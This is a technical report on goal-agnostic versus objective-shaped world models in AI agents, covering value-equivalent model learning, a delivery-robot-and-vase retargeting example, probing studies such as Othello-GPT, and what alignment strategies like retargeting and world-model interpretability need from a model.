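# Goal-agnostic and objective-shaped world models: what alignment strategies need from an AI's model of the world

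## World models, objectives and planners

A world model is the part of an artificial agent, or the information inside it, that predicts how the world changes, including in response to the agent's actions. An agent with such a model can compare actions before taking any. The idea predates the field of artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out alternatives on it. Engineers now train such models from data for robots and game-playing agents.

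A goal-agnostic world model has content that does not depend on which goal the agent pursues, so it can be used for goals that played no part in its training. An objective-shaped world model keeps information according to how useful it was for one particular objective. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because several alignment strategies use an agent's world model for purposes it was not trained for.

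### Three functions of an agent

An agent that plans uses a world model to predict what each available action would lead to, an objective to score the predicted outcomes, and a planner to search through possible actions or plans and pick one with a good score. In a chess program, the model is the rules of the game, the objective is winning, and the planner is the search through moves and replies.

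Alignment researchers often start from a similar division. The online essay *My decomposition of the alignment problem* splits an advanced AI into a world model, a general-purpose search that returns a plan for whatever target it receives, and a "targeting process" that builds the target, or objective, from variables in the world model. In this division, if the model has no variable for some feature of the world, the target cannot refer to that feature, however good the search is.

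Prediction, scoring and choice need not be separate parts of a system. A chess program has separate code for each, but a trained neural network is a large collection of numerical weights, and training does not require the three functions to be in different places. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a reason to expect overlap. A rule for acting predicts the next action from what has happened so far, and a world model predicts the next observation from that same history plus an action. Both are conditional probabilities that follow from one joint distribution over actions and observations, which a single network can learn.

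### Rewards, values and the Bellman update

Most research on learned world models uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. The state is the environment's condition at one moment. An observation is what the agent's sensors detect of that state, which may be only part of it. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

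Rewards measure immediate success, and a good plan often has to accept a poor reward now for a better one later. The value of a state therefore adds up everything that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here E is the average over chance events when the agent starts in state s and follows a fixed policy, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and r₂ is the reward for the step after that. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The function V, which assigns a value to every state, is the value function of that policy.

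Nobody has to sum the whole series at once. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, and an algorithm can apply this relation as a repeated correction:

V(s) ← E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. This step is a Bellman update.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot must carry a parcel from a depot to an office. Its policy is to go through a hall. Entering the hall uses energy and gives a reward of −1. Delivering the parcel from the hall gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. All values start at zero. The first round of updates gives the hall a value of 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 and the depot a value of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. In the second round, the depot's update uses the hall's new value and gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Further rounds change nothing, so the depot's value under this policy is 8.

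A second route goes through a gallery. Entering the gallery gives a reward of 0, but deliveries from there succeed only 80% of the time, so the gallery is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. From the depot, this route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A planner that compares the two routes picks the one through the hall.

The layout of the building and the 80% success rate are facts about the world, and they would stay the same if the robot's owner gave it another job. The rewards are specific to the job. The values of 8 and 7.2 depend on both the facts and the rewards, so they become useless when the job changes.

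### Two ways to train a model

One way to train a world model is to have it predict observations, as in Dreamer, a family of agents for video games and simulated robots. An encoder compresses each camera image or game screen into a latent state, an internal vector that summarises the situation. The model learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, while a decoder learns to rebuild the image from the latent state. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the decoder forces all information about the observations to pass through the model's hidden state. Once the model works, the agent learns its policy from imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latent states that the model produces for proposed actions without the agent acting in the world.

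Rebuilding every pixel takes a lot of computation, so some designs predict only the next latent state. The encoder can then collapse. In Zhu's extreme example, it maps every situation to the same constant, which makes prediction perfect but leaves no information in the latent state. Designers need to add something to the training to prevent this.

Reward and value can shape what a world model learns, and a model can also learn from them alone. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019). MuZero turns past observations into a hidden state, updates that state for each hypothetical action, and predicts three things from it: the reward, the value, and the policy that its own search would recommend. During training, the designers ran the model forward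 five steps at a time and corrected errors in those three predictions. They never trained the hidden state to match the screen or the board, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state that it need not match the true state of the environment.

MuZero's model can ignore whatever has no bearing on reward, which is appealing because it leaves the model much less to learn. This freedom did not visibly hurt MuZero's performance on its own tasks. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that DeepMind had given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

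Suppose the delivery robot sometimes knocks over a vase in the hall. The reward is −1 for entering the hall and 10 for delivering, whether or not the vase falls. A model that predicts only reward and value can treat a standing vase and a fallen one as the same state without making any error that training would correct. A model that predicts camera images makes an error if it predicts a standing vase after the vase has fallen, but the error is small if the vase fills only a few pixels.

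Researchers call the reward-and-value approach "decision-aware" or "value-equivalent" model learning. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) places MuZero in a line of such methods that includes the Value Prediction Networks of 2017. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) defines two models as value-equivalent for a stated set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates. Whether to call such models "world models" is partly a matter of taste. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots and other physical agents, defines the term widely enough to include models whose states consist of rewards and values, provided that they predict change over time in a form that supports decisions. This report uses the wide definition because it allows a direct comparison of what different models keep.

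### Separate components and goal-independent content

Discussions of world models often conflate two questions. The first, about architecture, is whether the agent has a distinct component that makes the predictions, which an engineer could take out and run alone. The second, about content, is whether the information in the model depends on the goal. All four combinations of answers occur.

| | Content largely independent of the goal | Content shaped by one objective |
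|---|---|---|
| **Distinct model component** | DreamerV2, which learns mainly from images | MuZero, which learns from reward, value and policy |
| **No distinct component** | A single policy that can pursue many different goals | A network that learned to plan from the rewards of one puzzle game |

Engineers can run the world model in DreamerV2, the 2020 version of Dreamer for Atari games, separately from the policy. The model also predicts reward, so it is only partly independent of the goal. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) tested how much each training signal mattered by stopping one at a time from shaping the latent state. Without the image signal, performance fell on 51 of 55 games. Without the reward signal, it fell on 22 and rose on 15. The paper suggests, based on the improvements, that representations not tied to past rewards may carry over better to new situations.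 *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) found a similar pattern in a variant that predicts representations instead of pixels. In the survival game Crafter, the variant scored 16.2%, compared with 12.7% when reward no longer shaped the model and 3.2% without the representation-prediction objective.

These experiments measure success at the same games that supplied the rewards. They show that the latent state was formed mostly by learning to predict, but not that it would serve an unrelated goal. The goal can also influence the model through the data. A reward-seeking agent avoids some places, so its model gets little practice at predicting what happens there.

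MuZero has a distinct model too. An engineer can feed its dynamics function any sequence of moves and read off the predicted rewards and values. This separability gives the engineer access to the model's predictions but doesn't add any information to them.

Agents with no distinct world model may still hold extensive general knowledge about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that are given a goal and pursue it. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, including sequences of sub-goals, then its choices alone determine an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions, and this model makes no reference to goals. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, if a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice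 shows which it is more likely to achieve, and enough choices of this kind can be used to estimate the underlying probabilities.

The guarantee has limits that bear on safety. For an event of true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With n = 51 and δ = 0, an event of probability one half comes out correct to within 0.1. For an event of probability 0.01 the permitted error is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions while its behaviour carried no trace of that event. Rare accidents are events of this sort. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely and a policy without randomness.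 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the last two assumptions and finds that the choices of a randomising agent yield a less accurate model.

The remaining combination appears in a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied this network, which learned by trial and error and had no world model in its design. They trained probes, small models that predict a chosen variable from a network's internal activations, to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes succeeded, and the pushes they predicted usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the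 researchers altered the activations to favour a longer route for a box, the agent solved the level by that route in 81% of cases, against 4% for random alterations of similar size.

So the network forms plans and acts on them, and the same activations hold both its predictions about boxes and its plans for them. The claim that its content is objective-shaped is an inference from its training, which rewarded only one task. Bush and colleagues did not test what the network leaves out. Sokoban is also a poor test for omissions, since nearly everything on the board matters to the solution.

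Training without a reward does not always yield a coherent model, though the left-hand column of the table might suggest otherwise. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. The network had learned a patchwork of local rules instead of a consistent street map.

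### What alignment strategies need the model to contain

Four alignment strategies rely on content that an objective-shaped model may lack.

Retargeting gives the planner a new goal but keeps its world model and search procedure. For this to work, the model has to contain the things the new goal refers to and predict how actions affect them, even if they were irrelevant to the old goal. For example, an owner can retarget the delivery robot to protect the vase only if the robot's model tracks the vase.

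Reading predicted consequences means that, before the agent carries out a plan, an overseer inspects what the agent expects the plan to cause. This requires the model to predict the outcomes the overseer cares about, even those that don't affect the reward, and to represent them in a form that a person or a probe can decode.

A side-effect measure penalises a plan for changing the world in ways its task does not require. The measure requires a world model that represents the features the task's reward leaves out. It usually also requires the model to predict what state those features would be in if the agent had done nothing.

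Interpreting the world model means working out which internal variables correspond to which things in the world. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* points out that people who knew this correspondence could set the AI's target by hand. The strategy requires that these variables exist and that each keeps its meaning across situations, including when the agent is pursuing a different goal.

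## What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Training on reward and value alone lets a model ignore things like the fallen vase. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this idea by defining when two models are interchangeable for a planner and calculating how much freedom that definition leaves. Their theory mostly concerns ideal models that satisfy the definition, so it shows what such training permits a model to leave out, but experiments are needed to find out what a real network leaves out.

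### Equal Bellman updates

The definition applies the Bellman update to any function v that assigns a number to each state, whether or not v is a value function. Write T_π v for the result of one update under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for the action a that the policy chooses. A learned model has its own predictions of the reward and the next state, so it produces its own update, T̃_π v. The model is value-equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

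T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The condition depends on next states only through the values that v assigns to them. If every function in V assigns the same value to two states, a model can predict one where the other would occur and still be value-equivalent. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, relies on this. It treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if the agent's value function for that goal assigns them the same value.

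Grimm and colleagues wanted such a definition because an agent's model has limited capacity. The common way to train a model is maximum likelihood, which means searching for the model that gives the highest probability to the state changes in the data. This spreads capacity over everything that happens, including things no planner will ever use. Grimm and colleagues argue that capacity should go to what planning uses.

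One of their proofs illustrates the difference with a deliberately crude model. The model has a single adjustable number for each state, the probability of staying there, and must divide the remaining probability evenly among the other states. Suppose that in a world with three states, the true probabilities from state 1 are 0.5 for staying, 0.1 for moving to state 2 and 0.4 for moving to state 3. Maximum likelihood sets the probability of staying to 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for each of the other two states. Now suppose the planner uses only one function, which is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. The value-equivalent model sets the probability of staying to 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for state 3. Its probabilities for states 1 and 2 are wrong, but the planner's updates are exactly right.

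The researchers also compared the two kinds of training in experiments. They recorded random actions in small test environments, trained models of restricted capacity on the data, and measured how well a policy learned from each model performed in the real environment. In Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms, and in a simple catching game, the value-equivalent models produced better policies at every capacity when V consisted of true value functions. The advantage was greatest for the most restricted models.

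### How the class shrinks

Each pair of a policy in Π and a function in V adds a requirement, so enlarging either set can only remove models from the class. If Π contains every policy and V contains every function, only the true model remains, or no model at all if the agent's network can't represent the true one.

If a model's rewards are correct and it gives the right updates for the functions in V, it also gives the right update for any linear combination of them, such as twice one plus three times another. Adding such a combination to V therefore doesn't narrow the class of models. Only a function outside the span of V, the set of all such combinations, narrows the class. Similarly, with four actions, four policies are enough to cover every possible policy, if each always takes one action and no two take the same one.

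Grimm and colleagues used this to bound the size of the class. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and suppose the rewards are known. If Π contains m independent policies and V contains k independent functions, the dimension of the set of value-equivalent models is at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

The dimension is the number of quantities in the model that can still vary independently. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs, and a model needs ten probabilities for each pair, one for each possible next state. Since the ten must sum to 1, an unrestricted model has 9 × 40 = 360 numbers that can vary independently. If m = 4, the bound is 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 when k = 5 and 0 when k = 10.

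Four independent policies cover all four actions, so five functions give five equations in ten unknown probabilities for each of the 40 combinations. This leaves at most five free probabilities per combination, or 200 in total. Ten independent functions give ten equations, which determine all ten probabilities.

The bound also depends on how varied the policies are. With one policy and all ten functions, it is still 10 × (40 − 10) = 300, because a single policy tests only one mixture of actions in each state.

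The number of functions needed to determine an unrestricted model grows quickly in realistic settings. If a building contains 20 objects and each can be intact or broken, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. Determining the model completely would take at least that many independent functions, unless the designers built in assumptions about how the objects behave.

### Proper value equivalence

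The functions in V can be arbitrary, and most of them are not the value function of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped the arbitrary ones in *Proper Value Equivalence*. Repeated Bellman updates for a policy converge to that policy's value function from any starting point, so they required only that the model get that value function right. A model is proper value-equivalent for a set of policies Π if every policy in Π has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

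A model that meets this condition for all policies is sufficient for optimal planning, because every policy has its true value in the model, and so the policy that looks best in the model is also best in the environment. The paper shows that meeting the condition for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is enough.

Only the true model satisfies the 2020 definition when all policies and all functions are included, but many models generally satisfy the 2021 definition even when all policies are included. In Four Rooms, the researchers sampled one of these models and followed the best policy in it. The model predicted many diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow, but these errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value.

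In a more extreme construction from the paper's proofs, the environment moves an agent from state to state, while the model leaves the agent where it is and adjusts the reward to compensate. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, with a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. A model in which the machine never changes state, but collects 0.526 per step in A or 0.474 per step in B, gives the same two values even though it gets every transition and reward wrong.

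If part of the state has no effect on value, the model can predict anything about it. Let x be the part of the state that affects value and y the part that does not. The paper shows that, for any fixed y₀, a model that predicts x correctly and always predicts y = y₀ is still proper value-equivalent. If x is the delivery robot's position and y is the condition of the vase, one acceptable model predicts that the vase never breaks, and another predicts that it is broken after the robot's first move.

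This result requires the value of every policy in Π to depend only on x. The value of a policy that turns back when the vase is broken also depends on the vase, so adding that policy to Π would force the model to track the vase. An agent whose internal state contains no information about the vase cannot follow such a policy, so its own behaviour will not test whether the model tracks the vase. The agent also doesn't need such a policy to deliver parcels well.

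Practical algorithms come with weaker guarantees. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the agent's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies, because any policy left out might be the only optimal one. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that the training losses in this family, as researchers normally use them, do not always lead to the correct model and value function. A trained agent may therefore make errors that perfect value equivalence would rule out, in addition to the omissions it allows.

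### When a new goal is safe

Suppose an engineer keeps an agent's predictions of state changes but replaces the old reward r with a new reward r′. The planner now uses the update

r′(s, a) + γ × (the model's average of v(s′))

and the question is whether this gives the right number. The 2020 definition leads to an answer in three steps.

First, suppose the old model was value-equivalent for V, its old reward was correct, and the policies in Π covered all actions. Its updates then matched the true ones. Subtracting the same reward from both leaves the average of v(s′), so the model predicts this average correctly for every function v in V after every action.

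Second, averages are linear. If the model predicts the right average of v₁ and of v₂, it also predicts the right average of 2v₁ + 3v₂ or any other linear combination. Its averages are therefore correct for every function in the span of V. This span result is Proposition 1 in the 2020 paper.

Third, the planner starts with a function and repeatedly updates it for the new goal. If every function it uses lies in the span of V, and r′ is correct, every update is correct and the planner reaches the same plan as it would with the true model.

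So a new goal is safe for a value-equivalent model if the functions used in planning for it lie in the span of V and its reward is supplied correctly. Grimm and colleagues state the span result for a fixed reward, and this criterion applies it to a change of goal. "Safe" here means only that the planner's calculations are right. A goal that reverses the sign of the old reward, such as preventing deliveries instead of making them, can meet the criterion. Reversing the reward reverses the sign of each policy's value function, and the span of V contains the negative of every function in V.

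This argument requires both the old and the new reward to be correct. The old one matters because errors in reward and in state prediction can cancel. Suppose a model overstates a reward by 0.9 and understates the average of v(s′) by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two errors cancel, and the update for v is correct. For the function 2v, the prediction error doubles while the reward error stays the same, so the update is wrong by 0.9. The proof of the span result in the paper's appendix works for every linear combination only if the model's reward is correct.

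A reward can also depend on the outcome of an action, such as whether something broke. The planner then has to calculate the expected reward from the model's predictions, and the reward function itself has to pass the span test.

The model may still be good enough to plan for a goal that fails the criterion, either because it learned more than value equivalence required or because its errors are too small to change which plan looks best. But value equivalence doesn't guarantee this, and a goal can easily fail the criterion. In the world with 10 states and a V of five independent functions, almost any function picked at random lies outside the span.

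### The robot and the vase

Suppose the delivery robot has two new routes from the depot to the office. The short route takes two moves, and the robot breaks a vase on the first. The long route takes four moves and leaves the vase intact. The routes meet at the office door, and the last move on each goes through the door and delivers the parcel. Delivery gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

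On the short route the reward comes on the second move, so the route is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the long route it comes on the fourth, so the route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. These values are the same whether or not the model tracks the vase, so the robot takes the short route either way.

The owner now changes the goal by subtracting 1 at delivery if the vase is broken. In a faithful model, the short route is worth 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the long route is still worth 0.729, so the planner switches to the long route.

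A model without the vase can't represent this distinction. When the robot reaches the office door, the model is in the same state whichever way the robot came, so the reward for delivery must be the same constant c for both routes. The short route is worth 0.9c and the long route 0.729c. For any positive c, the planner picks the short route and the robot breaks the vase.

An engineer might estimate c from past deliveries. If the robot broke the vase in half of them, c is 0.5 and the planner still takes the short route. If the robot always took the best route for the old goal, it broke the vase every time, so c is 0 and the two routes tie. With a larger penalty, c could be negative. The planner would then prefer the long route to the short one, but only because the long route postpones the loss, and it would score higher still by never delivering the parcel.

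A model can also have a variable for the vase and predict it wrongly, as in the 2021 construction. The owner can then write the new reward correctly, but the planner applies it to a false prediction.

| Model | Old goal: short and long route | New goal: short and long route | Choice for the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the vase correctly | 0.9 and 0.729 | 0 and 0.729 | Long |
| Has no vase, with c = 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.729 | 0.45 and 0.3645 | Short |
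| Predicts that the vase is always intact | 0.9 and 0.729 | 0.9 and 0.729 | Short |
| Predicts that the vase is always broken | 0.9 and 0.729 | 0 and 0 | Tie |

All four models are equally good for the old goal, so no test of the robot's deliveries would distinguish them. The owner could get the right behaviour by penalising the short route directly, but would need to know in advance which route breaks the vase, which is the kind of thing the model is supposed to predict.

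The span criterion explains the failure. For the new goal, standing at the office door with the parcel is worth 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. Every function the robot needed for the old goal has the same value in both states, so every linear combination of those functions does too. The new value function is therefore outside their span.

Adding more goals about position would not help. The robot has five possible positions (the depot, two places along the long route, the door and the office) and the vase has two conditions, which makes ten states. Suppose the robot can attempt a move in any of four directions, and that V contains five independent functions of position. Every goal that concerns only position is now safe, including delivery to a new place on the long route. The general bound for this case is the 200 from before, but because the robot's moves are deterministic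 in this example, only 40 numbers remain free. They are the probabilities, for each state and action, that the vase is broken afterwards. The model must get everything else right, but it can give these 40 probabilities any values.

### How much trained agents leave out

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) considered the reverse problem of when an agent's values are enough to reconstruct how the world works. They studied Q-values, which give the value of taking an action in a state and following a policy afterwards.

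The values for a single goal may not determine how an environment works. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the best value of a place depends only on its distance from the exit. If two places are equally far away, you can't tell from the values which one an action leads to. Letcher and colleagues also prove that, for any number of states from four up, there are environments whose workings remain undetermined even if you know the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor for a single reward.

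Several goals can remove the ambiguity. In a finite environment with chance events, goals whose reward functions span the state space are generally enough. Spanning it takes at least as many goals as there are states, but far fewer goals are needed if each action can lead to only a few states. In a finite environment without chance events, almost any single goal is enough, because almost every reward function gives each state a different value.

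This last result does not apply to the vase example. A reward function chosen at random would assign different numbers to an intact and a broken vase, but people write reward functions for particular purposes, and one written for delivery gives both the same number.

The same paper's experiments are the best evidence that agents can learn more than their goals seem to require. The researchers trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then searched for the model of the arm that best fitted the agents' Q-values. The Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model came close to the best possible result on new goals, including one to reach a certain joint velocity, although the original rewards depended only on position. In a second task, with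 a car on a hill, the models extracted from an agent trained on position goals and an agent trained on velocity goals were almost the same.

These agents went well beyond what the theorems guarantee, since four goals do not come close to covering a continuous space. But velocity affects where the arm or the car will be next, so an agent must take it into account to predict its success at reaching positions. The vase doesn't affect the robot's later deliveries. Letcher and colleagues accordingly suggest only that agents tend to encode an accurate model of "all dependent environment variables". Their extraction method also starts from a full description of the state. Where the Q-values leave something undetermined, the basic version of the method keeps part of its initial guess, so a plausible prediction about the vase could come from the method rather than the agent.

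Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested omission more directly, using a Dreamer-type model and artificial images. The images contained four slowly changing variables and a distracting pattern that varied much more. A simple probe could recover the four variables from the images with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 would mean it accounted for all of their variation. So if the variables were missing from the latent state, it was not because the images lacked the information.

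Probes of the model's latent state recovered the four variables with an R² of only 0.10 when the model learned to predict one value that combined them, and 0.765 when it learned to predict all four. Vakalis then varied the number of independent targets from one to four, and the probes found the same number of independent directions in the latent state each time. Giving a single target more weight in training did not add a second direction. This is close to what the span result suggests, although the theorem describes what a model is allowed to omit and the experiment measured what one kind of network did omit. The targets were linear combinations of the variables in an artificial environment, so the exact match may not carry over to ordinary rewards.

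The gap disappeared in another of Vakalis's environments, where each observation showed the four variables directly. There, learning to reconstruct the observations was enough to put all four into the latent state, and a value target added nothing. A small vase in a busy camera image is probably closer to the environment where the gap appeared.

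## Finding out what a trained model represents

Value equivalence describes what a model can leave out, but an engineer who wants to use a particular agent's model has to find out what it contains. Training produces a large set of numerical weights but no explanation of what they mean. Researchers search for a chosen variable by training probes on the network's activations. They then change the activations to see whether the network uses the information the probes found.

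### Why a readable model would help

Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that people could align an advanced AI if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. People care about things like whether a vase is intact, but an AI receives sensor readings, and goals about readings are the easiest to write. A robot rewarded for camera images without broken glass could succeed by pointing its camera at the ceiling. If engineers could find the variable in the world model that represents the vase, they could define the goal in terms of the vase itself.

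Ruthenis describes three ways to continue from there. Engineers could train the existing AI further towards the new target. They could keep the world model, discard everything else and train a new policy on it, so that the old AI's goals would have no influence. Or they could write a search procedure by hand and run it over the model. Possible targets include human values, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) and following instructions as the person giving them intended.

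He gives two main reasons to expect readable world models. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that which ways of summarising the world are efficient depends largely on the world itself, so different AI systems should converge on similar concepts that people can also understand. The other is that many parts of an advanced AI, including its planner, would draw on the same world model, so the model's contents would need a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once instead of deciphering it one variable at a time.

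Neither reason guarantees that the model will represent a particular variable. Ruthenis himself cites the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which concerns the information an AI needs to perform its task optimally. In his example, an AI that learns to drive keeps track of heavy clouds, because they predict rain, and discards data about planes overhead. Nobody could then use its model to define a goal about planes.

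Ruthenis also reports evidence that current language models have no single consistent store of facts. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but did not mention it when the topic was Rome. He suspects that researchers have not found unified models partly because they have missed existing ones, and partly because such models become useful only in more capable systems. An AI with broad goals has to connect information across subjects. For example, if it plays chess against someone while arguing with them, the argument may affect how that person plays.

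In the comments, one reader objected that a world model can divide up the same facts in many ways, several of which may roughly match a human concept, and that training affects which of these ways the AI's model lacks. Engineers therefore can't expect to find good goals in the model of an arbitrary trained AI. They also have to influence how the AI learns its model. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of abstraction it had a use for. He accepted that "human values" might be too muddled to locate, but expected corrigibility and faithful instruction-following to be more definite, and noted that his essay assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis.

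His concession limits the strategy to AIs whose training gave them a use for the concepts people want to point at. A system that deals with people on many subjects may need most of those concepts, but an agent trained on one narrow objective may not.

Another commenter observed that the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI has enough capacity to learn faithfully, and that people can understand. The commenter thought that trees and dogs probably meet these conditions. Others doubted that the hypothesis would extend to something as complicated as human values. Ruthenis replied that complexity alone would not exclude a concept, since an advanced AI would also need complicated concepts such as human psychology.

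A further objection was that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. An agent can know what a paperclip is without wanting to make paperclips, and Ruthenis had not claimed otherwise. He plans to use the interpreted model as the foundation for an agent with a chosen goal. A later proposal, *Research Agenda*, would build a world model that has no agent on top of it from the start. It warns that a model powerful enough to be useful could be dangerous even without an agent, and that the process that builds the model might develop its own goals.

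### Probing and its controls

Reading a model begins with a list of variables that an overseer cares about. The engineer needs the true value of each variable in many situations. These values can come from a simulator or from people who label recordings. A probe predicts only the variable it was trained to predict, so this method cannot reveal an important variable that nobody thought to list.

The engineer runs the model in those situations, records its activations and trains a probe to predict the variable from them. The model's own weights stay frozen, because otherwise training the probe could add the information it is supposed to detect. The simplest probe is linear: it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The engineer then tests the probe on held-out data, from situations not used to train it. A high score shows that the variable can be recovered from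 the activations, but not that the model uses it.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. They trained a small language model on move lists from 20 million random but legal games. The lists didn't include board positions, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear one, was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer.

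The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board by itself. To check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, whose activations still carried some information about the moves. The probe's error rate there never fell below 25.4%, so the probe's own computation does not by itself account for its accuracy on the trained network.

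Two other controls are common. The engineer can shuffle the true values among the examples, which should make the score drop to chance. If the probe still does well, that points to a flaw in the test. The engineer can also probe for something known to be in the activations. If the probe doesn't find it, the probe is not working.

The last step is to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked for boards that could never arise in legal play.

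These results show that the network used its representation of the board, but not that it always needed to. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that late in a game the same network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board became readable. They suggest that the network may have a simpler method for nearly full boards.

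To test a variable by intervening on it, engineers also need some behaviour that depends on it. Editing the delivery robot's representation of the vase would not change the robot's route, because its current goal does not involve the vase. The engineer would have to look for a change in the model's predictions, such as a different next camera image. Even a variable that the model uses may be predicted badly. Vakalis notes that a latent state can contain a variable whose future the model predicts wrongly, so engineers also need to compare the imagined effects of actions with the real ones.

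### Coherence tests

Later work supported the Othello result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned similar features of the board. A test that matched these features to the board without labelled examples reached up to 99% accuracy.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether a network's outputs are consistent with any single correct model of its world. They designed new tests that use only the network's outputs, and showed why legal next moves are weak evidence of such a model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that chooses at random has no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

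Their tests check longer continuations. In the compression test, the researchers give the network two sequences that lead to the same position, and it should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different positions. If a continuation is possible from only one of those positions, the network should allow it only after the sequence that leads there.

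The models that gave directions in Manhattan, which Quanta Magazine described, came from this study. Their internal states appeared to encode the current location, but they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it had streets with physically impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers. A successful probe for location therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has a map a planner could use for a new route.

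Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games did well, and the one trained on championship games did poorly. Li and colleagues' probes show a similar gap, with a best error rate of 9.4% for the championship version. That version learned from games played to win, but it also had far less training data, about 112,000 games instead of 20 million, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

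### Three questions about a variable

Probing a finished model shows what it contains but not why. Vakalis divides the explanation into three questions, which can have different answers for the same variable:

- **Reachability:** does any training signal contain enough information to identify the variable?
- **Admission:** does the variable enter the latent state?
- **Assignment:** if the model could have got the variable in several ways, which one does it use?

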